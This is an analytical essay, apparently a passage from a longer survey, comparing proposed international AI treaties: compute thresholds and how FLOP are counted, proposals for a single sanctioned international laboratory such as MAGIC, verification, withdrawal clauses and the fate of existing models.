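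Dalrymple's thresholds would instead rise slightly every day, on a published schedule. He was answering the overhang objection, that ending a pause all at once would cause a sudden jump in capabilities. He gave no rate, but an increase of 0.1 per cent a day would compound to 44 per cent over a year. If someone discovered a more efficient way to train models, a neutral international board of experts could vote to lower the thresholds through a very fast formal procedure. Developers could plan around this scheme, but it depends on the board finding out about the discovery, which the company that made it would have a strong incentive to keep secret.

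Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Another article says an international agency would adjust both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate about creating it. The draft does not specify what majority the conference needs, or who would adjust them if the agency were never created.

A yearly review might also be too slow. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep blocking models with that ability. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

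MIRI's agreement allows faster changes. The director-general of its technical body can alter the thresholds immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either country could therefore block every permanent reduction, even if new algorithms had made the cap useless, though perhaps no two rivals would sign without such a veto.

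The same agreement lets the technical body authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for safe purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. An earlier draft, published online in September 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in Article IV but requires a two-thirds council vote for these exceptions. In the November version, the director-general decides what is safe, and a council member who disagrees must use its veto.

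According to the review, Biden's order put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of revising its FLOP numbers, and the AI Act gives the same task to the EU's AI Office.

### What counts as one operation?

Two treaties that forbid training above 10^24 FLOP can still permit different models, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. A 32-bit operation works on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because chips process shorter numbers faster.

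Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, this would exclude operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which can't have been the intention. Inspectors would need a conversion rule, and the draft doesn't contain one. If they converted by bit length, a 16-bit operation would count as half and an 8-bit operation as a quarter. The cap of 10^24 would then permit 2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 4 × 10^24 in 8-bit.

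DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training, largely in 8-bit arithmetic. If all of it had been 8-bit, the total under Miotti's definition would be 3 × 10^24 ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10^23, and the treaty would allow a model close to the state of the art in 2025, even though it is meant to stop such models.

Scher and colleagues closed this gap. Under their agreement, inspectors calculate the total number of operations in the format the developer used, convert it to the 16-bit equivalent, and use the higher of the two numbers. DeepSeek-V3 would count as 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the cap. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic wouldn't help a developer either, because each operation would count twice.

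Dalrymple had noticed the problem in 2023, before Miotti wrote the treaty. He proposed a "standard FLOP" with a fixed weight for each format, such as 1.0 for 8-bit multiplication, 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.3 for 32-bit. The differences are small because he wanted the weights to reflect how much each format improves the finished model. He offered them as a starting point for negotiation and thought that experiments should settle the final values.

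Dalrymple would also have counted the compute used to train any earlier model that a run built on, and any model that had generated its training data, going back to September 2021. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^22 FLOP on further training of gpt-oss-120B. Dalrymple's total would be about 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from OpenAI's original training. Under MIRI's agreement, only the new 5 × 10^22 FLOP would count if gpt-oss-120B predates the agreement, so the company would need approval but would not be breaking the ban.

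## Why pair a ban with one permitted international laboratory?

A compute cap that applies to everyone also restricts researchers trying to learn how to build powerful AI safely. Some supporters of a cap in 2023 therefore made an exception for a sanctioned laboratory, a single internationally run institution that alone may train models above the prohibition threshold. Other supporters thought this exception would defeat the cap's purpose.

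### Hogarth's Island

The idea reached a wide readership about two weeks after the open letter, when the *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter, had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it.

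Hogarth looked for a precedent in biology. Governments very strictly regulate experiments that give viruses new abilities, and have at times halted them. By contrast, a company with a new drug only has to get it through clinical trials. Hogarth wanted God-like AI to be regulated like the virus experiments and narrowly useful AI like the drugs. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would work on God-like AI inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the experts had proved them safe.

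Hogarth's real-world model was CERN, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory. He admired it for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research, and said he would support a practical plan to turn the AI companies into something similar. But CERN is a better precedent for joint ownership than for a monopoly. Cost, rather than law, keeps countries from building a second Large Hadron Collider. AI chips were on open sale, so the Island would need a ban and somebody to enforce it. Hogarth thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest hardware, because he expected the models of 2024 to use up to 100 times as much compute as the largest existing ones.

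On 22 May, six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested something milder in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the leading developers would need to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need an agency like the IAEA to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits, and restrict how widely a developer could deploy a system.

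The three did not propose outlawing developers who stayed out of the joint project. They thought stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it was falling every year and more organisations were trying. A halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. A plan for one permitted laboratory faces the same difficulty, because it requires stopping everyone else.

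UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. But by March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too many-sided and the countries and companies involved were too varied.

### The four features of MAGIC

The October 2023 paper on a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) turned the exception into an institutional plan. The consortium closely resembles Hogarth's Island, though Hausenloy and colleagues do not say they took the design from him. They cite his essay and OpenAI's statement only in a list of calls for international governance.

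MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. "Exclusive" means that only MAGIC could train models using more than 10^24 FLOP. In some versions, outside researchers could still use its computing power remotely through a "compute bank" that monitored what they ran.

MAGIC would put safety ahead of speed when building models. Its scientists would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. They would first try to match existing capabilities with a provably safe system, and only then slowly go beyond them. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

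Hausenloy and colleagues mention two candidate designs. "Cognitive emulations" would imitate human-like processes so that their limits are predictable. The "Open Agency" model would separate a system's knowledge of the world from the parts that plan and act. The researchers concede that neither could compete with an ordinary model trained on more compute. This is an important part of their case for a ban, because less safe systems would outcompete these designs on an open market.

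Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, and monitor their lifestyles. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and people who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. The site should be neutral, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

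The paper cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that governments can keep such secrets. The American army hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is a poor example because MAGIC would have to prevent leaks to rival states, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while the public knew nothing about it.

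Finally, the laboratory would belong to all the states that signed its treaty, and they would share what it produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expected its first products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If its scientists later managed to control more general systems, members would also share the economic gains.

### What its designers conceded

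Each feature has drawbacks, and the paper acknowledges most of them. Safety research could be slow, and there was little empirical evidence that safer designs would work. The research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller conventional model and the method leaked, a developer could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

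Putting everyone in one institution would also reduce the variety of approaches, and the paper acknowledges that many independent groups would probably make faster progress. As a compromise, it suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this network would be harder to secure and control than a single institution.

Openness to all nations similarly conflicts with secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the ban but far fewer people to be admitted to the most advanced research. They did not address the scheme's political feasibility, but expected it to begin with national moratoria in the United States and a small group of other countries that oversee most advanced AI development.

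### Cloud companies as enforcers

The ban would at first rely on cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Each member state would order the providers in its territory to refuse any training run above the threshold, and members would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service.

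A run of 10^24 FLOP would be easy to notice in one provider's records. At 40 per cent utilisation, it takes about 690,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. But a developer could train to 5 × 10^23 FLOP with one provider, save the weights, and finish with another. Neither provider would see a run above the cap unless they pooled their records. The rule also wouldn't cover an army or a company that trained on its own chips. Google, which rents out computing power and also trains frontier models, would have to police itself.

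In the longer term, the paper proposes controlling the hardware. Members would keep a directory of chips, an idea borrowed from Shavit, and would refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that did not sign or did not comply. The paper cites Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. The ban would be harder to manage than that estimate suggests, because the proposed cap was only about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and considerably more organisations could have exceeded it.

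### Laboratories with a ceiling of their own

Tolga Bilge's 2023 treaty blueprint, TAISC, also limits the laboratory's training compute. Its Joint AI Safety Laboratory could exceed the cap on everyone else, but only up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have allowed a model of about GPT-4's size but not a much larger one.

A Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, tied the limit to risk instead of compute. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed a general treaty with separate protocols for particular problems. The protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

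| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Who may build the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Two | Manageable | Licensed developers, under common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the joint international laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety measures exist |

The laboratory would also need permission to develop a tier-three system. A political council would grant it, on the recommendation of a separate agency, if the potential benefits to the world justified developing the system. A scientific commission would assess the risk of each type of system using tests for dangerous capabilities and proxies such as training compute.

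When experts disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give most weight to the most cautious estimates. Suppose the council tolerated a 1-in-10,000 chance of global catastrophe per year, the limit nuclear plants typically have to meet for severe damage to the reactor core. If estimates for a proposed model ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the council would use the 1-in-100 estimate and forbid even the laboratory from building the model. Experts disagree at least that widely about advanced AI, so the rule might allow the laboratory to build very little. In their scenario where capabilities advance rapidly and nobody has learned to control them, the laboratory does refrain from training the most powerful models possible.

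### The case for keeping one laboratory open

Supporters of the exception believe that a total ban could defeat its own purpose. If researchers must show that they can control powerful systems before a halt ends, somebody has to experiment with such systems. Some abilities appear only at larger scales, so work on small models may miss important problems. But MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in use, including some trained with hundreds of times the compute it would permit for new ones, and safety researchers could study those without an exempt laboratory.

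The laboratory also gives states without a leading AI company a reason to support the plan. They would otherwise have little influence over the technology but would suffer from any disaster it caused. The proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues offers them a voice and a share of the benefits, and sharing a discovery costs almost nothing once it is made. This incentive is weaker for the United States and China, which would give up a lead. It also depends on the laboratory's success, because it would have few benefits to distribute if it stopped work for lack of a safety proof.

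The paper draws a parallel with the Montreal Protocol, under which industry replaced CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, with safer substitutes. A laboratory might similarly supply a safe replacement for the banned AI. But chemists could test whether a substitute harmed ozone, and there is no comparable test for whether a superhuman AI will stay under control.

The strongest argument is that a monopoly would end the race. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give this as their reason for confining tier-three systems to one laboratory, since competing companies or countries may cut corners on safety. But it is the ban that would remove the competition, because without it a joint laboratory would be one more competitor. The laboratory would reassure each government that, if such a system is built, its rival will not control it alone.

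### If nobody can build it safely, why exempt anyone?

Critics of the exemption agree with supporters of the cap that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If so, a system that escapes human control is just as dangerous whether it escapes from OpenAI, the American military or an international consortium. Tighter security at the laboratory does not help if the system can outwit the people guarding it.

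These critics also argue that if the threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, they say, the laboratory should not cross it either. They add that a rule without exceptions is easier to defend politically, because people can accept that nobody may build something that might kill everyone but will resist being told that only a more responsible group may build it.

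The dilemma is less tight than it looks, because a low cap leaves a wide range of uncertain cases above it. In that range the number of attempts matters. If each run carries the same independent risk *p* of catastrophe, then

chance of catastrophe over *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each run carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, 50 runs by competing companies carry a total risk of 39 per cent, while two runs by a single laboratory carry 2 per cent. A monopoly would then greatly reduce the risk, even if its scientists took no extra care. But if each run carries a 50 per cent risk, the laboratory's two runs carry a total risk of 75 per cent. The objection is therefore very strong for someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger and much weaker for someone who thinks a careful developer would probably succeed.

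The drafters reply that the exemption would not free the laboratory from safety requirements. MAGIC would stop if it could not prove a system safe, TAISC sets a numerical ceiling on compute, and the fourth tier of the Framework Convention binds the laboratory as well as everyone else. A fixed ceiling is the easiest to enforce, though it is as much a guess as any other compute threshold. MAGIC's rule would let the scientists who want to continue judge their own proof. The Framework Convention gives that judgement to other bodies, which is better, but they would still have no reliable way to assess a model that does not exist yet.

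### Who would control the laboratory?

If the laboratory succeeded, it would have the most powerful technology in the world, and whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. A host government might seize the building, or a group of members might take over its management. Members could also leave the treaty and take scientists who had learned the most advanced techniques at the laboratory.

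Hausenloy and colleagues relied mainly on wide membership and shared benefits to prevent this, which gives members a claim on the results but no way to enforce it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide authority among five bodies, so that the people who run the laboratory do not also set the rules, monitor compliance or settle disputes. They also suggest a further protocol to prevent concentrations of power. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal, would let states keep the ability to intervene against the central body, by means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral action in extreme cases. This would protect members against a takeover but also give each of them some power to disrupt the laboratory's work.

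Scher and colleagues at MIRI answer a similar charge, that their halt would enable authoritarian government. They admit that governments could misuse centralised chips and the monitoring of researchers, but reply that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving control of it to perhaps one to ten people. This is a good defence of a halt, under which nobody has a superintelligence, but a weaker defence of a laboratory that is trying to build one.

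### Who kept the laboratory and who kept the ban?

Several campaigners proposed both a laboratory and a compute cap without clearly linking them. On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI safety summit, experts published a letter calling for a treaty with global compute thresholds and a "CERN for AI safety", according to Content Engine LLC's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). The letter's list of components, reproduced in *Urging an International AI Treaty*, describes a shared centre for safety research and safe AI development but does not give it the sole right to exceed the thresholds.

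| Text | Joint laboratory | Rule for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, April 2023 | The Island | No attempts to build God-like AI |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | One of two options for coordination | Inspection above a threshold |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | MAGIC, above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
| *Urging an International AI Treaty*, October 2023 | A centre for pooled safety work | Compute thresholds that fall over time |
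| TAISC, 2023 | Between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Miotti, November 2023 | No exemption for MAGIC | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | For tier-three systems only | Licences in tier two, a ban above it |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Possibly, as a condition for ending the halt | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Blueprint, November 2025 | Run by middle-sized powers | Competition at the frontier |

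Miotti kept only the ban in his draft treaty, a month after he helped propose MAGIC. The treaty names TAISC as a source of some of its principles, so he knew of two designs for a laboratory when he left one out.

MIRI rejected the laboratory. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their plan, citing the MAGIC paper, but object that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Their plan includes a globally monitored development project only as one of the conditions leaders might set for lifting the restrictions, whereas MAGIC would start work as soon as the ban began.

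MIRI's drafts could still allow some work above the cap. Article IV of the September 2025 version lists safety evaluations among the possible exceptions. Each exception would cover a particular activity and would not give one institution a standing right to train larger models. Article III of the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* lets members make voluntary contributions for research on alignment and on interpreting models. The money would fund work in member states, loosely following the model of an IAEA network of nuclear security centres.

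The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* also combines a joint laboratory with a ban on unsafe AI, and would admit companies and states on equal terms. Cass-Beggs returned to the subject in a paper with Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy on how to design a joint laboratory. PYMNTS summarised the paper.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, keeps the laboratory for nearly the opposite purpose. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) urge "bridge powers", middle-sized economies with substantial AI resources, to build frontier models together. (The first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not MIRI's David Abecassis.) The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, whose writing the MAGIC paper cites when discussing a network of laboratories.

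Abecassis and colleagues are concerned about dependence on the United States and China, which they say have about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A country that buys American or Chinese models risks losing access to them, and one that does without them may fall behind economically and militarily. Training a model costs the same however many people will use it, so several countries can share the expense. Abecassis and colleagues also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

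Like Hogarth, they cite CERN as a precedent, but also Airbus, the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. Airbus fits their plan better because they want the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps overtake it. They count on new European data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even with chips no faster than those in the earlier examples, one such centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

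## What did the first treaty texts of 2023 say?

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Campaigners hoped governments would start work there on a treaty to limit AI training. Four texts describe the kind of treaty they wanted: the TAISC blueprint, an open letter whose organiser had also led the work on TAISC, the demands of the protest movement PauseAI, and a draft treaty by Miotti dated 1 November. Only Miotti's is a complete legal text.

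### A blueprint and a letter

Tolga Bilge, who led both the blueprint and the letter, was a mathematics student with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The letter's press release, which Content Engine LLC carried, calls TAISC a first attempt at a concrete blueprint for an AI safety treaty.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* gives TAISC's compute limit for companies as 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The limit would have set commercial training back more than three years, while the joint laboratory could have used as much compute as the most advanced training runs of the time.

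The letter gives no figures. It calls on governments to set up a working group at the summit to develop a treaty blueprint. Besides compute thresholds and a shared laboratory, it says the treaty should include a commission similar to the IAEA to monitor compliance, and "safe APIs", which would let people in any country use approved models over the internet. A government has less reason to join a race to build its own models if its scientists and companies already have access to good ones.

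"Threshold" could mean a level at which inspection begins or a maximum that nobody may exceed. The organisers meant a maximum, since their press release describes limits on how much computation anyone can use to train a model. But Yoshua Bengio wrote in a statement issued with his signature that systems beyond some level of capability should be "demonstrably safe". A licensing system could satisfy that condition, so the list of signatories is weaker evidence of support for a ban than it looks.

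The list of signatories was still impressive for a text that proposed a treaty. It included Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council, Victoria Krakovna, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board. Neither company signed. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation, thought the plan was practical and lacked only political will.

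### PauseAI's demands

According to Wikipedia, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The version of its proposal discussed here dates from October 2024, so some details may have been added after the summit.

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Large training runs and model releases would need approval from an international agency, which would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. Inspectors would monitor energy use, financial records, chip factories and data centres, and whistleblowers would have incentives to come forward. The treaty would permanently ban training systems beyond GPT-4 if researchers never learn to control them.

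Universal membership is a very demanding condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, so nearly universal treaties are possible, but that convention has been in force since 1997. If every country had to sign before a halt could begin, one small country could delay it for years. PauseAI avoids this delay by asking individual countries to begin at once, above all the United States, or even California alone. It also wants the treaty because it doubts that any of them would hold back for long while rivals kept training.

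The proposal also covers a future in which anybody could train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Governments might then have to restrict improvements in chips and the publication of more efficient training methods. PauseAI suggests enforcing a publication ban with the means states use against illegal pornography. But an algorithm can be a few lines of mathematics that thousands of researchers have a professional reason to share, and the American attempt to restrict RSA encryption shows how such a ban can fail.

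### Miotti's fourteen articles

Miotti called his draft the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. It began as joint work with Akash Wasil, then his colleague at ControlAI, but the current version lists only Miotti. The accompanying policy paper, *Taking control*, also listed both as authors originally, but the version dated 30 September 2025 lists only Miotti.

The first article defines terms, and the second sets the two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, the ban covers possession and use as well as development.

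In the licensed tier below the ban, the treaty requires developers only to have suitable safeguards. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil proposed a much stricter requirement, that companies produce positive evidence of safety. For example, a company might show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, or that getting around the model's restrictions would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They offered these only as illustrations and admitted that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe in this sense.

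A regulator who applied the paper's standard strictly would turn the licensed tier into a second ban. That ban would start as low as 10^21 FLOP, which a single chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second can reach in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The treaty's milder wording avoids this, but it lets developers proceed without the proof that Miotti and Wasil thought necessary.

They took nuclear safety as their model, but the comparison is less helpful than they suggest. The American regulator's 1986 goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer that its neighbours face from all other causes. They describe it as requiring less than a 0.1 per cent chance that a reactor will increase cancer risks nearby. Engineers can compare a reactor with the regulator's real goal because doctors know roughly how many people die of cancer anyway, but there is no such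 baseline for an AI system escaping human control.

### Drills, hotlines and good-faith talks

States would also prepare and test plans for an AI emergency. As Miotti and Wasil described it, officials would need to detect the danger, raise an alarm and then use a "kill switch", by which they meant an arrangement for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model.

In one of the drills, the government imagines that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. Officials then contact OpenAI and have the company take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drill would show whether officials knew whom to call and how long the company took to act. A government could hold one without a treaty. The drill would not help with a model that people had already downloaded, because no company could switch off all the copies.

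Other clauses are meant to help governments trust one another. Signatories would open a hotline, protect whistleblowers, and report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware and how much of it they have. They would also negotiate in good faith to end any AI arms race and work together so that the benefits of safe AI reach all countries. This last duty could discourage a country with leading companies from signing, since that country would be expected to share the most. It is also vague about what anyone would share, because Miotti left out the joint laboratory that was supposed to produce the benefits.

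Finally, the parties would negotiate over an international agency to enforce the treaty. Until they agreed on one, the yearly conference in Geneva would be the treaty's only working body.

### Which earlier treaties did Miotti use?

Miotti credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC for the draft's principles. He and Bilge later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, one of the 2024 drafts.

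Miotti's clause borrows its wording from Article VI of the NPT, which commits parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race. The clause replaces the nuclear race with an AI one. The precedent is discouraging, because Article VI has bound the United States and Russia since 1970 and both still have thousands of warheads.

The idea of banning a whole class of technology for everyone comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT, by contrast, lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The convention also required states that joined with chemical weapons to declare them and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors. Miotti adopted the universal ban but did not include inspectors.

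The closing articles follow the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. Miotti's list of references doesn't include it. In both texts, a state may leave if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and it must describe those events in its notice. The NPT has a similar clause, but the sentences about notifying the treaty's depositary and the delay that follows match the 2017 text almost word for word. The title and the articles on ratification and official languages match it too. Some of this is standard United Nations drafting, so the overlap by itself doesn't show that Miotti wanted to follow the 2017 treaty's approach.

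No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, so its ban on possessing them binds only countries that have none. An AI treaty would have the same defect if only countries without large AI companies joined.

MIRI was more explicit about the sources for its own draft agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names Article I of the NPT as the model for the opening article, which commits the parties not to develop or deploy superintelligence.

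### Reports without inspections

The duty to report chip sites depends on two vague terms. One is "large concentration", which the draft does not define by number of chips. California's SB 1047 later put the threshold for a large cluster at about 100,000 fast chips. A government that read Miotti's treaty the same way could leave out a site with 1,000 of these chips, even though that site could train a model with 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

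The definition of "advanced hardware" is too broad to help. It covers powerful chips that can be used to build a system above the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and many chips can do that given enough time. A gaming card one-sixth as fast as the chip in the earlier example would need about six months. The definition does not distinguish AI hardware from consumer hardware, although Miotti and Wasil had argued that monitoring would spare ordinary consumers because the two differ substantially.

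Even with better definitions, Miotti's draft would give nobody the right to check the reports. A government that suspected another of secret training could negotiate or seek another peaceful settlement, whereas any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another party's territory. Without inspections, governments might train models in secret, as Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons under the IAEA's early rules.

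Miotti's treaty commits its parties only to negotiate about an inspection agency, even though the rest of the treaty depends on one. One reason may be that AI had no existing inspectorate. The NPT assigned some of its work to the IAEA, which had been founded in 1957, more than a decade earlier, as the annotated treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* points out. AI had no equivalent, so that annotated treaty, which came later than Miotti's, commits its parties to creating an agency.

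Miotti's choice is defensible because governments can sign a short text sooner than one with hundreds of pages of inspection rules, and because states strengthened the IAEA's powers after it had begun work. But the NPT at least required its non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards, whereas Miotti's ban could be in force for years before anybody could verify compliance. During that time, a government that feared its rival might cheat would have little reason to stop first.

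### What happens to models that already exist?

The ban on possession has no exception for models trained before the treaty, so existing models such as GPT-4 would have had to be deleted. Deleting GPT-4 would at least have been possible, because OpenAI and its partner Microsoft controlled the copies.

The limit would have been harder to enforce for Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023 for anyone to download. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times the limit. Everyone who had saved a copy would have possessed it illegally. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would have been legal at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

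A strict reading has some logic. If models above the line are dangerous, the existing ones are dangerous too, and a ban that spares them rewards the companies that trained them in time. But no one had shown that GPT-4 or Falcon was dangerous in the sense the treaty was concerned with, and *Taking control* states that the frontier systems of the time were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. Fear of future models would have led governments to withdraw a product that millions of people used. Governments would also have had no reliable way to confirm that every copy of a downloaded model had been deleted.

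Sparing existing models, as MIRI's later agreement does, would have served the treaty's main purpose at a much lower political price.

### In with two signatures, out in six months

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. The advantage of the low number is that the United States and China could have started the ban by themselves. But any other two states, such as Iceland and Malta, could also have brought the compute cap into force, even if it didn't bind anyone capable of exceeding it.

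The treaty banning all nuclear tests shows the danger of the opposite rule. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and in 2023 it was still not in force after 27 years. To avoid both problems, a drafter could have required ratification by the few states with most of the world's AI chips.

A state could leave six months after giving notice. That is twice the period in the NPT, but it gives little protection against a country that has prepared. Under Miotti's draft, states would report their chips but keep them, so a government could build a data centre with 100,000 fast chips and then announce its withdrawal. Once the six months were over, it could train past 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The delay would give the other parties some chance to change its mind, but they could not count on the cap to keep a former member far behind.

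### A treaty within twelve months

*Taking control*, by Miotti and Wasil, sets out how governments might get from no rule to a signed treaty. One major country, the United States or Britain, would first issue an immediate order forbidding training above a certain amount of compute. It would then set up its kill switch, with a register of large training projects, direct lines to their developers and a small team to watch for danger. After that it would propose an international treaty, for which Miotti's text could serve as the draft.

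In Miotti and Wasil's plan, the treaty would go to a second summit six months after the Bletchley summit, and most of the major AI powers would have signed it after twelve months. A table in the same paper, however, has Britain calling the second summit after three months. Miotti and Wasil refer readers to a similar route in a 2023 essay by Anthony Aguirre, who later wrote *Keep the Future Human*.

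Starting in one country makes sense. Companies based in the United States were building the most advanced systems, so an American cap would have covered most of the frontier immediately. It would also have forced officials to learn how to monitor data centres before they had to do it across borders. Britain was a much weaker candidate because far fewer of the leading companies were based there.

The first country to act puts itself at a disadvantage immediately and benefits only if others follow. An American cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training another GPT-4 while leaving Chinese companies free to try. PauseAI, which also wanted countries to act alone at first, thought they would not accept such a disadvantage for long. The plan by Miotti and Wasil allowed only a few months between the national rules and international coordination, so the disadvantage would have been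 brief if everything had gone well.

They counted on public support. In the polls they cite, 82 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI development, and 78 per cent of British voters wanted a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI. ControlAI, where both of them worked, had commissioned the British poll. These figures show a general willingness to regulate but not support for this particular treaty, since a person could say yes to either question and still object to a treaty that took GPT-4 away.

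Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti and Wasil defined three grades for its outcome. An "insufficient" summit would leave companies to govern themselves. An "adequate" one would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems. An "excellent" one would commit to concrete limits. The summit's declaration mentioned possible catastrophic harm but accepted no limit on growth, so it falls below "adequate" on their scale.

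The first step also failed. President Biden's order of 30 October came from the right office but only set a reporting rule. A second summit met in Seoul in May 2024, slightly later than planned, but it had no compute-cap treaty to consider.

The European Union, Britain and the United States did sign an AI treaty within the twelve months, but a very different one. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) describes its purpose as keeping AI systems in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the convention makes exceptions for national security, defence and research before release. Training runs normally take place before release, so the convention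 does not restrict most of what Miotti wanted to prohibit.

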